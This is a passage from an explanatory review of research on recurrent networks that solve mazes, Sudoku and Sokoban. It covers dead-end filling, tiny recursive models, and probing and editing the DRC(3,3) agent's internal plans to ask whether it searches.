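Filling a dead end never blocks the route, because a route that entered such a square would have to leave the way it came. Each filling leaves a smaller tree. A tree with more than one square has at least two dead ends, and once the only two are S and T, the tree is a single line between them, which is the solution.

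The rule is well suited to a convolutional network, because each square needs to know only about its neighbours. With 1 for open and 0 for closed, one convolution and two ReLU units per square are enough:

```
s   = 4·(this square) + 2·(start or target) + (number of open neighbours)
new = ReLU(s - 5) - ReLU(s - 6)
```

In each round, an open square stays open if it is the start or target, or if it has at least two open neighbours. All dead ends shrink at the same time, so the number of rounds depends on the longest side branch, not on the length of the solution, and a long corridor without branches needs no rounds.

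Now add a loop:

```
# . . . . . #
S . # # # . T
# . # # # . #
# . . . . . #
```

The upper route takes 8 moves and the lower one 10. Every open square except S and T has at least two open neighbours, so the procedure fills nothing, however many rounds it runs, and leaves both routes marked. To find the shortest path, a network has to compare route lengths, for example by spreading values from the target as in value iteration. Training on trees doesn't require this comparison, because a tree has only one path from S to T.

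Knutson and colleagues ran the dead-end filling algorithm on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. DT-Net's output matched the algorithm's exactly on 98.8% of them, including cases where both were wrong. PI-Net's output often looked similar but had pieces missing, so exact matches were rare.

DT-Net matches dead-end filling only approximately, since it fails for some start positions that dead-end filling can handle. Bansal and colleagues' networks also recovered after their state was set to zero, which the simple rule above could not do because it cannot reopen a square. DT-Net's procedure must therefore be able to rebuild its answer from the input. Knutson and colleagues suggest that the networks may learn the simplest procedure that fits their training data, and that the failures on loops may be a case of goal misgeneralisation.

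If so, training on mazes with loops should produce a better procedure. Knutson and colleagues kept the training size at 9 × 9 and opened each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with a small probability. A 9 × 9 picture shows 5 × 5 cells and has 16 such walls, so a probability of 1% gives about 15% of the mazes a loop. This change raised overall accuracy sharply, particularly for DT-Net's design. But the new networks extrapolated to larger mazes less well than the networks trained only on trees, and their outputs no longer matched any procedure the researchers could identify. DT-Net's design and a simpler implicit network generalised about equally well after the same training, so the choice of training mazes seems to have mattered more than the choice between these architectures.

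### Small recursive networks on grid puzzles

In 2025, two small networks that reuse their layers many times drew attention with results on hard grid puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced one of them, HRM, and a collection of difficult Sudokus called Sudoku-Extreme. The other main tests were Maze-Hard, where the task is to find the shortest path in a 30 × 30 maze, and ARC-AGI, where the task is to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

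HRM has two modules, one that updates its state often and one that updates a second state less often. The answer comes from the slower state. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with an answer y and a working state z. TRM updates z six times, using the puzzle, y and the current z, and then updates y once. Three such rounds make one step, and the network takes up to 16 steps, for a maximum of 672 layers in sequence.

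Deep supervision scores the answer after every step, cuts off the gradients, and continues training from the current state. Like the progressive loss, it requires the network to improve an answer from whatever state it has reached.

| Test | HRM (27 million parameters) | TRM (5 to 7 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55% | 87% |
| Maze-Hard | 75% | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 8% |

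Independent checks soon cast doubt on whether HRM's two-level design was responsible for its results. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, found that deep supervision raised HRM's accuracy from 19% to 39%. Hierarchical recursion raised it only from 35.7%, with an ordinary single pass, to 39.0%. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) also credits data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training puzzles.

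Yet merging TRM's two states into one lowered its Sudoku accuracy from 87.4% to 71.9%. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) attribute this drop to overfitting. In their runs, a plain single-state network solved over 99% of its training puzzles but under 58% of the test puzzles. They then built a single-state network whose channels change at different speeds, and read the answer only from the slower half. With the same number of parameters and amount of computation as TRM, this network scored 3.8 points higher on Sudoku-Extreme and matched it on Maze-Hard. A slowly changing memory therefore seems to help, but it does not require a hierarchy of modules.

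Hardly anything in these networks is convolutional. HRM uses Transformer layers, whose self-attention lets every square draw directly on every other. TRM does the same on most tasks, but for Sudoku it mixes the squares with dense weights instead, which raised accuracy from 74.7% to 87.4%. The layers that process each square separately share their weights across the grid, so they are equivalent to 1 × 1 convolutions. But information passes between squares only through self-attention or the dense weights, both of which connect the whole grid, so the receptive-field limits of convolutional networks don't apply. The Sudoku version of TRM cannot run on a larger grid, for the same reason that DRC(3,3) cannot.

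The Sudoku and maze results also concern a different kind of generalisation, from a few examples to new puzzles of the same size. Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles, all 9 × 9, and Maze-Hard has a single maze size. High scores show that a network can generalise in this way. These studies come closest to the earlier experiments in varying the number of iterations. Glass and colleagues cite a finding that TRM solves a growing share of hard Sudokus as it runs far beyond the number of iterations used in training. They also cite work in which the network got stuck in wrong final states and random noise helped it escape. Choosing among several noisy runs brought TRM to 98.75% on Sudoku-Extreme.

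## Does the network trained on Sokoban behave as if it plans?

The maze and Sudoku networks learned from correct answers, whereas DRC(3,3) learned only from rewards for its moves. If it plans in Sokoban, it learned to do so without being shown examples of plans. Whether it does plan depends partly on the definition of planning, which differs among researchers who have studied the network.

### What counts as planning

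Many definitions of planning in reinforcement learning require explicit look-ahead, in which the agent uses a model of its environment to work out which situations its actions would lead to, and chooses accordingly. The DRC has no component that does this. Guez and colleagues object that such definitions concern the mechanism and leave out its effect. They ask whether a definition should exclude a deep network that had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly.

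"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" therefore tests behaviour. A planner should handle new positions, because it can work out an answer for each one, whereas no network can memorise an answer for every position. It should learn from relatively little data, because the rules of a game are simpler than a list of which positions are good. It should do better with more time to think, especially where a wrong move cannot be undone.

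Bush and colleagues define planning by what happens inside the agent. The agent must form plans, which are sequences of potential future actions, and evaluate them by predicting their consequences. The plans must also influence what it does. This definition still requires prediction, but not an explicit model. It is close to the classical AI view of planning as a search for actions that lead to a goal. It covers only planning at the moment of decision, not the use of a model during training to improve later play.

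Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value.

Suppose a program keeps one route for each box, detects when a wall blocks a route, and repairs it. The program forms plans, checks them and acts on them, so it plans by Bush and colleagues' definition. It does not search, because it never compares two plans to pick the better one. Guez and colleagues would judge it only by its results.

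### The Boxoban levels

Boxoban has three sets of levels: unfiltered, medium and hard. The unfiltered levels come straight from the generating program. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1), erased its state before every move, and kept only newly generated levels that this network failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a DRC(3,3) on unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. They then took 3,332 levels from a separate medium set, all of which this network had failed to solve in ten attempts.

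"Medium" therefore means difficult for a small network with no memory between moves. That network solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels, so a high score on them is weak evidence of planning over several moves. Medium levels are better for testing whether memory or extra computation helps, although the way Guez and colleagues selected them also makes such a benefit more likely.

### Scores after a billion moves

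Guez and colleagues trained each network on unfiltered levels for a billion moves. A game lasts at most 120 moves, so this is more than eight million games. The table shows the share of new unfiltered levels that each network solved:

| Network | After 20 million moves | After 1 billion moves |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| Residual network (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
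| I2A, which simulates futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3), whose state is a flat list | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC, which has a search tree built in | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

In these 2019 results, the three networks with special machinery for planning did worse than the ordinary convolutional network, which surprised researchers who expected planning to need such machinery. (I2A had scored 90% in its original study, which used a pre-trained model and an unlimited supply of new levels.) The flat LSTM has the same number of layers and ticks as DRC(3,3), so recurrence alone does not explain the DRC's success. The networks also differed in size, but the published parameter counts don't reliably show by how much, because Taufeeque and colleagues learned from the original researchers that some of them were misprints.

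The ResNet, which keeps no state between moves, solved 96% of unfiltered levels, so a network can solve nearly all of them by treating each position afresh. It still left four times as many unsolved as DRC(3,3). The gap in solve rates is larger on medium levels. After Taufeeque and colleagues trained both designs on unfiltered levels for two billion moves, DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of medium levels and the ResNet 59.4%, while their solve rates on unfiltered levels were less than two percentage points apart.

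### More boxes and less data

Guez and colleagues also trained networks on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven, on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, the performance of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5% and that of DRC(1,1) by 18.5%. An earlier study reported a loss of 34% for I2A. A memorised table of positions would not help with seven boxes, because no seven-box position occurred in training. But a good rule for handling one box can often handle each of seven, so this result is better evidence against memorisation than for planning.

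The DRC was also data-efficient. After 20 million moves it solved 80% of levels, while no other network in the comparison had passed 25%. DRC(3,3) also generalised well from only 10,000 training levels. When Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) to imitate an expert's moves, the larger network again generalised better, although both had similar errors on small training sets. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on learning from reward. It may come from an architecture that suits grid puzzles, whether or not the network plans.

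### Comparisons with model-based agents

MuZero, a DeepMind system, learns a model of its environment and runs a tree search in that model before each move. Taufeeque and colleagues say the DRC rivals MuZero on Sokoban, and Bush and colleagues say the DRC outperforms it.

Published learning curves support this for early training. *Thinker* (2023) introduced an agent, also called Thinker, that learns how to use a learned model. After 50 million frames, Thinker solved 95% of Sokoban levels and the DRC 93%. The other agents, including MuZero and the model-based Dreamer-v3, solved at most 45%. The curves don't show which agent would be best after longer training. Guez and colleagues' table covers 20 times as much training, and in it I2A rose from 21% at 20 million moves to 84% at a billion. The DRC's 93% comes from Guez and colleagues' original results. Taufeeque and colleagues note that a DRC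 retrained for the Thinker study learned considerably more slowly and peaked lower.

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared how well the internal states of different agents predict the agents' next five moves in Sokoban. They reserve the word "planning" for agents that use a simulator or a world model, and class the DRC as an "implicit" planner because it only shows planning-like behaviour. They trained each agent for 25 million moves, then trained a separate network to predict the agent's actions.

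For MuZero, the predictor got all five moves right 40% of the time when given only the position and the current move, and 87% of the time when also given the simulated future that MuZero had visited most often. Access to the DRC's hidden state improved predictions only moderately, as did access to the activations of an ordinary convolutional agent that Chung and colleagues had classed as non-planning. As they point out, the DRC's hidden state might contain plans, or it might just describe the position in a form that is easier to learn from, and their test could not distinguish between these explanations.

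### Extra time to think

Extra computation can help a network only if it has something left to compute. Guez and colleagues tested whether it helps by forcing trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same image. On 5,000 medium levels, these extra steps raised the success of DRC networks by about 5% but did not improve a flat LSTM.

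Taufeeque and colleagues found almost the same gain for their DRC(3,3) with six thinking steps, and broke it down by level:

| Effect of six thinking steps | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.9% |
| No longer solved | 2.2% |
| Solved either way, with a higher score | 19.0% |
| Solved either way, with the same score | 50.2% |
| Solved either way, with a lower score | 5.3% |
| Unsolved either way | 16.5% |

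For every three levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it failed about one that it had solved without it. Half of the levels showed no change.

The gain was larger on harder levels. When a level needed more thinking steps, its shortest solution tended to be longer. However, the number of steps needed was hardly related to the number of positions that A\* search had to examine, so the network probably doesn't explore positions the way A\* does.

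The effect appeared early in training, mostly within the first 70 million moves. On hard levels it grew a little until about 200 million moves and then stayed constant. On medium levels it slowly shrank. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network gets better at judging when a medium level needs more time, so forced thinking would add less.

The effect does not require repeated ticks within a move. Bush and colleagues gave two other DRCs five thinking steps on medium levels. DRC(9,1), which makes one tick per move, solved 5.3% more levels with these steps. DRC(1,9), which makes nine, solved only 0.8% more, a gain too small to be much evidence.

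Thinking steps seem to help mainly by preventing greedy moves. On levels that DRC(3,3) solved only with extra time, Taufeeque and colleagues found that without that time the agent put the first box on a target about four steps too early. In one example without thinking steps, the agent pushed a box one square to the right, then started to move a second box towards its target and blocked the only way through for a third. When given six thinking steps, it delivered the second box first, which left room for the others.

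Extra thinking steps help only up to a point. Success on medium levels fell slightly beyond 16 steps. The network solved one level from another collection with 0 to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more. This resembles the overthinking of the early maze networks. By contrast, a search program that stored its best solution so far would not lose it by running longer.

### Pacing in cycles

Sometimes the agent walks a few steps and returns to where it started without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Pacing may be useful, even though it looks like a flaw that training should have removed. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, but each step also gives the network three more ticks before it pushes a box, and a push may be irreversible.

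Six steps of pacing reduce the score by 0.6 points, and failing a level forfeits the 10-point bonus. Considering only these two amounts, pacing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than six percentage points. Training also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a six-step delay cuts the present value of the bonus by 17%. Pacing is therefore worthwhile only on levels where the network is likely to make a mistake without it.

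The timing of the cycles fits this. On medium levels, most start within the first five moves. Taufeeque and colleagues also used a probe to read the planned box moves from the network's state on hard levels. At the start of a cycle, the probe's F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 100% is perfect, was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other games. The score then rose about 60% faster per step during cycles than outside them.

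Forced thinking steps could largely replace the agent's pacing in cycles. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five moves. In another test, Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent stand still when it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 moves, about the length of a typical solution.

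Taufeeque and colleagues added a no-op, an action that does nothing, because the standard game has no separate action for waiting. They trained new networks for 800 million moves, with a penalty of 0.1 points for each ordinary move and 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 points for each no-op, depending on the network. If the agent paces to gain time, it should wait instead when the penalty for waiting is lower, and the total time spent on both should stay about the same.

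That is roughly what happened. As the penalty for no-ops shrank, the networks used more of them, while the total number of steps spent waiting or walking in cycles stayed constant or fell slightly. Some cycles remained, so a small part of this behavior may be accidental.

The experiment shows that the agent does not need the walking itself. The other tests show that the time it takes is useful, because extra computation raised the success rate and made cycles unnecessary. The new networks solved about 60% to 70% of medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues call this similar performance, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is about twice the gain from thinking steps.

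The researchers also call pacing "purposeful" and "deliberate". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that training favoured pacing because it gives the network time to compute. A probe trained to detect from the network's state whether the agent was in a cycle did little better than always predicting a cycle.

### Where play breaks down

Even with six thinking steps, DRC(3,3) failed to solve almost 19% of medium levels. On the hard set, a DRC(9,1) trained on medium levels solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while Guez and colleagues' tree search, guided by the much smaller DRC(1,1), solved 94% in ten hours.

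The search program, Levin tree search, explores sequences of moves in an order guided by the network's output. Levin tree search took about 11 seconds per level and DRC(9,1) took less than one second, assuming both ran on all 3,332 levels.

The comparison does not isolate the value of search, because the two methods used different networks and different amounts of time. But the tree search did better even though it used the weaker network, which suggests that systematic exploration finds solutions that the DRC misses. Ten hours of thinking steps would probably not bring the DRC up to the tree search's performance, since DRC(3,3) stopped improving at about 16 steps.

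Some of the network's failures look elementary. In one Sokoban level, Taufeeque and colleagues watched DRC(3,3) push a box onto a target, push it off, put a second box on the same target, and repeat this indefinitely. They compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a problem described in 1973 that planning programs fail to solve if they handle subgoals one at a time. Such cases are rare, and the network usually handles the boxes in the right order.

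In a level built with two equally good paths, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. Once it has pushed a box into a position that makes the level unsolvable, it tends to walk in cycles until time runs out. These cycles can't help it solve the level, so Taufeeque and colleagues excluded cycles after the last box placement from the no-op experiment.

### Could good heuristics explain the behaviour?

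Bush and colleagues raise the objection that complex learned heuristics might produce the DRC's planning-like behaviour. Such a heuristic would pick a promising move from features of the position, without working out the moves that follow. For example, it might always push the nearest box towards a free target but never into a corner.

Heuristics could explain much of the network's performance. The DRC(1,1) with its state erased and the ResNet both solved about 95% of unfiltered levels, although neither could continue a computation from one move to the next. The ResNet could still have planned within a single move. Good rules for handling single boxes might also work on levels with seven boxes.

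The effects of extra time are harder to explain this way. A rule computed in one pass gives the same answer however often the network applies it to the same position. Extra steps might help only because the network's state is blank at the start of a level and takes a few steps to reach its normal working condition. If so, the gain should not depend much on the length of the solution, and we would have little reason to expect pacing where the represented plan is unusually poor.

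A better version of the objection is that the heuristic itself takes many steps to compute. For example, dead-end filling in mazes can take many rounds but never compares two routes. DT-Net's output nearly always matched this procedure, yet it would have passed at least two of Guez and colleagues' tests, because it handled larger mazes and benefited from extra iterations. A Sokoban network that gradually marked promising and dangerous squares could pass those tests too, and could also learn to pace back and forth until the marks stopped changing.

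Guez and colleagues could answer that a computation that adapts to new levels and avoids traps has the important effects of planning, whatever its mechanism. That may be enough for many practical purposes. But the mechanism affects which new situations the network can handle, as DT-Net's failures on mazes with loops show. A network that compared complete plans should also be able to reject endlessly swapping two boxes on one target.

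Memorised positions and one-step rules therefore cannot fully explain the behaviour, but heuristics that take several steps to compute still could. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search in their sense of the word. Distinguishing a plan from an iterative heuristic requires testing whether the network's internal state contains a sequence of future moves, and whether changing that sequence changes what the agent does.

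## How does the Sokoban network build its plan?

To test whether DRC(3,3) contains a plan, researchers first try to predict its future moves from its state using a probe, a simple model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. They then edit the state and check whether the moves change. The second step is needed because a probe can succeed even if the network never uses the quantity it predicts. The activations describe the board, which already contains some information about where the boxes will go.

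### Reading future moves from the state

Bush and colleagues studied a DRC(3,3) of their own, which they trained for 250 million moves on 8 × 8 boards. They guessed that the network plans square by square, and defined two labels for every square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the side from which the player will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, or "never".

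These labels depend on how the agent plays the rest of the game, so the current picture does not contain them. For each label and layer, Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe that takes the 32 numbers of the cell state at one square and outputs a score for each of the five possible answers. Each probe has only 160 weights, too few to work out a solution on its own. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the input picture.

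The probes on the network's state did far better than those on the picture. Expanding the input from a single square to a 3 × 3 patch helped the picture probes considerably but hardly helped the state probes. The network therefore seems to store each square's future move at that square. Over the whole board, the decoded moves usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a step missing.

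The decoded plans also improve with time. Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of each of 1,000 games. Over these ticks, the probes' predictions of what the agent would later do became steadily more accurate.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own DRC(3,3), using levels from Boxoban's hard set. Their box-direction probe predicted over 90% of box moves correctly even 50 steps ahead. They could also read future box moves from the ResNet. Its plan improved from layer to layer but not from move to move, because the ResNet keeps no state between moves. A network can therefore represent a long plan without recurrence, but it needs some memory to keep improving the same plan from move to move.

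### Changing the plan

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues used levels with a short and a long route. The player had to walk to the boxes in one type of level and push a box to a target in the other. They built 25 levels of each type by hand, then rotated and reflected them to get 200.

The probe has a vector of weights for each answer. Adding the vector for "never" to the state at squares on the short route should remove this route from the plan. Bush and colleagues did this at every step, and also added the vector for the first move of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size:

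| Layer | Player's route | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random baselines are averages of five very uneven results, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some random vectors must have sent the agent the long way quite often. The comparison is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

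These levels were simple and had only two sensible routes. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test with 24,000 cases from the hard set. If h is the state at a square and p is the probe's vector for the desired direction, they changed the state to

h' = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for that direction to at least α. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The table compares how well four probes predicted the future with how often editing the state changed the agent's action as intended:

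| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Effect on average | Effect in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of player moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts well, but editing the state along its vector rarely changes what the agent does. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough to show that the network uses that vector to choose its actions. The network may compute the next box as a by-product, or use this information in a form that the vector does not capture.

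The "best case" success rate counts a move as a success if any of its three alternative directions works without an obvious deadlock. For box moves, this rate is much higher than the average because the network tends not to carry out an edited plan that would trap a box, for example against a wall. When the researchers stopped editing the state, the network usually returned to a better plan, so it keeps revising its plan rather than simply carrying out a stored list of moves.

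### Path channels

Interventions of this kind show that the network uses its plan, but not how it constructs one. To find that out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined the 96 hidden-state channels of the same FAR.AI network one by one. They sorted them by what their activations represent:

| Group | Channels | What the activations represent |
|---|---|---|
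| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Player movement | 10 | The direction in which the player will leave a square |
| Combined path | 29 | Moves in two or more directions |
| Next move | 8 | The player's next move, at the player's square or over the whole board |
| Entities | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups are the path channels, 59 in all. If the box-right channel is active at a square, the network's plan is to push a box to the right from there. Some channels represent a planned move with negative values, and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board. A route is a chain of neighbouring squares whose activations each point to the next square. A longer route needs no extra memory at any one square, which suits a network that applies the same filters everywhere.

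This format has a weakness when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this by using short-term channels for moves in roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for moves roughly ten to fifty steps ahead. Suppose one box will move right from a square and another will later move down from it. The short-term channel for "right" is active and suppresses the one for "down", while a long-term channel stores the later move. Once the first box has moved, the suppression ends and the "down" move is transferred to its short-term channel.

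The box routes also determine where the player should walk. To push a box down, the player must stand above it, so the player-down channel copies the box-down channel one square higher. Other player channels add the path from the player to the box. Four of the next-move channels then pick out the move at the player's square, and four more spread it over the whole board by pooling. The dense layer turns this signal into an action.

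Taufeeque and colleagues tested these labels by editing the channels in 10,000 game situations. Editing the pooled next-move channels changed the action as intended in 99.7% of cases, and editing the box-movement channels did so in 86.3%, slightly better than their earlier probe. Editing the player-movement channels worked in only 53.2%, partly because these channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test also included situations where the player was.

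A further experiment tested which channels carry the plan from one move to the next. The researchers ran the network on the previous picture from a blank state and copied the result into selected channels. Those channels kept whatever the network could compute in one step but lost everything older. The solve rate on medium levels then fell as follows:

| Channels without long-term memory | Fall in solve rate |
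|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row rules out the number of channels as the explanation. But the loss from the other 37 channels is not negligible, so the network also stores some information outside the path channels.

### Starting and extending a route

The encoder produces the first pieces of a route. Its combined 9 × 9 filters can detect a box or target a few squares away. For a box-down channel, the filter activates squares below a box and above a target, so the network starts a route at both ends. The filter for one box-right channel, however, starts routes only at the box and the player.

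The 3 × 3 filters between successive states then extend these pieces. Taufeeque and colleagues call them plan extension kernels. Some copy the activation one square forwards, in the direction of the push, and others copy it one square backwards. In this simplified example, `B` is the box, `T` the target, and `d` an active square in the box-down channel:

```
board    start    after one update    after two updates
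B        d        d                   d
.        .        d                   d
.        .        .                   d
.        .        d                   d
.        d        d                   d
T        .        .                   .
```

The two pieces meet after two updates, whereas extending the route from the box alone would take three.

Other kernels make turns by copying activation from one direction's channel to another's. These turn kernels have smaller weights than the kernels that extend a route straight ahead, so the network extends a route in a straight line first and turns mainly where the line cannot continue.

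The kernels encode part of the game's rules, since a box that the player pushes right moves one square right. On their own, they would also extend a route past its ends. The encoder and the channels that mark targets prevent this by adding negative values there, and walls have a similar effect.

Averaged over many channels, the kernels have strong weights in the direction of extension and weak ones elsewhere. Many individual kernels between box-down channels also show this pattern, but most do not. Describing the kernels as straight or turning therefore simplifies what the weights do together.

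### Pruning a dead end

The kernels that extend a route also spread negative values along it. If one end of a route hits a wall, the negative value there weakens the route at the neighbouring square, then at the next one, and so on. This removes a failed branch from its closed end, as dead-end filling does in a maze, but it acts on planned moves and leaves the network's representation of the floor unchanged.

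Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20 × 20 level. A route growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight up or turn. The kernel for going straight was stronger, so the route continued up until it met a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall. Negative activation from the second wall spread back along this branch and weakened it at the junction. The other branch could then grow, and by the tenth step it had joined the route coming from the box.

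To check that the negative values caused this, the researchers made the values at the second wall positive. The network then kept the branch and planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 other levels, in places where a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that negative values in short-term channels have other uses too, such as choosing between directions and avoiding deadlocks.

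### Choosing between two equally good routes

A box sometimes has two routes of the same length to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues built such a level, in which the box can go down and then right, or right and then down. The sketch below shows a small version, with the box in the top left corner. `d` and `r` mark squares from which the network plans to push the box down or right:

```
both routes        after the choice
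dr   r    d        d    .    .
d    .    d        d    .    .
r    r    T        r    r    T
```

Early in the first step, the path channels already show both routes, and the two directions are about equally active at the box's square. The network extends both routes, but the player can push the box along only one of them. In the short-term channels, each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others at the same square, so a small lead grows until one direction dominates. Here "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does, so it dominates at the box's square by the end of the second step, and the other route then disappears.

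Such competition can turn a tiny difference into a clear decision. For example, suppose that at each update, each direction's new activation is 1.5 times its old one minus half of the other's old one, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, the gap doubles at each update until clipping limits it. After six updates, "down" is at 1 and "right" is at 0.

When the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This shows that competition between these channels selects the route on this level. Long-term channels are not part of this competition, so the network can also store a later move through the same square in a different direction.

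### Other training runs

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same structures in four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained from different random weights. They used an automatic method that labels channels by how well they predict future moves. On the original network, this method only partly reproduced the labels assigned by hand, with an F1 score of 73.7% for box and player channels.

All four networks had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend routes in both directions. Most also showed the pattern of competition clearly. The mechanism therefore arose in more than one training run, but all four networks have the same architecture and play the same game.

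The competition appeared within the first 1% of the original network's training. The weights between directions were near zero for the first 10 million moves and had the right pattern by 19 million. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their own network after every million moves for the first 50 million, and the copies with more accurate probes also gained more from five thinking steps. This would be expected if thinking steps work by improving the plan, but both measures might also rise simply because the network is getting better at the game.

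### Is this search?

Bush and colleagues say the algorithm resembles a parallel bidirectional search, which explores from the starting position and the goal at the same time until the two explorations meet. They based this on decoded plans that grew from both boxes and targets, often for several boxes at once. Some plans changed after a route proved impossible, and others assigned a box to a new target. Later evidence from the extension kernels confirmed that plans grow from both ends.

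In their first study, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not search, partly because they could see it change its plan for a box but could not find competing plans present at the same time or a mechanism for comparing them.

The researchers also trained probes to read the network's estimate of future reward. A probe on the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer. A probe on the average of each channel did almost as well, which suggests that the probes were mostly counting the squares on the player's planned path, since the number of remaining moves nearly determines the reward. Probes on single squares explained 41% to 79%, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes were detecting the values of different plans.

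The comparison with A\* also did not support search, since levels that were harder for A\* did not clearly need more thinking steps. But this is only weak evidence against search, because A\* examines positions of the whole board. Different levels could be hard for a search method that builds a separate route for each box.

The later study supplied some of the missing evidence by showing that, on the level with two equally good routes, the network represents two partial plans at once and selects one. The earlier probe was probably poorly suited to finding this because it was trained to predict only the moves the agent eventually made. Taufeeque and colleagues' own definition of search allows partial plans, so the remaining dispute is whether the network evaluates them by their outcomes.

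In one experiment, researchers edited the network's starting state to contain two unfinished, competing routes for a box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and kept the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one. It therefore does not compare the routes' lengths, and it normally finds short routes because they usually connect first.

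The network's method may still count as search even if it doesn't compare the lengths of complete paths. Breadth-first search doesn't compare them either, yet it finds a shortest path because it reaches the goal by that path first. In the network, blocked routes lose activation and connected ones gain it, which is a limited form of evaluation. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the result "sort of a value function" in the slides for their 2026 conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

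The evidence supports a search over routes for single boxes, with pruning and selection. There is much less evidence that the network compares complete plans for all the boxes. It considers each box separately and has no single representation of what the whole board would look like after a series of moves. This could help explain why it sometimes keeps swapping two boxes on one target, as each box may have a good route there. In the 2026 conference proceedings, Taufeeque and colleagues call the algorithm "planning-like", which fits this narrower reading.

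### Larger boards

If the convolutional layers contain a general method for building routes, it should also work on boards larger than 10 × 10. The dense layer cannot run on such boards, so in their first study Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that predict the next move at every square. They combined these predictions using the average, the maximum and the share of squares with a positive result. The replacement has 135 parameters instead of about 800,000, and it chose the same move as the original network 77.9% of the time on medium levels.

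They then tested the network on levels that people had designed for other collections, with a limit of 1,000 moves:

| Board size | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than 10 × 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

Part of the network's method carries over to larger boards, since in several collections the largest level it solved had three to four times the area of a training level. The decline in the table reflects difficulty as well as size, because many of the larger levels would be hard at any size. The network solved 87% of a collection made for children and none of the 50 levels in the original Sokoban collection. Replacing the dense layer probably also caused it to fail some levels, because the replacement led to a different move than the original layer more than a fifth of the time.

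Long, simple levels separate size from difficulty better. Taufeeque and colleagues made zig-zag levels in which boxes must be pushed through a series of lanes. The network solved these levels up to a size of 15 × 15 but failed on every larger one, however many thinking steps it had.

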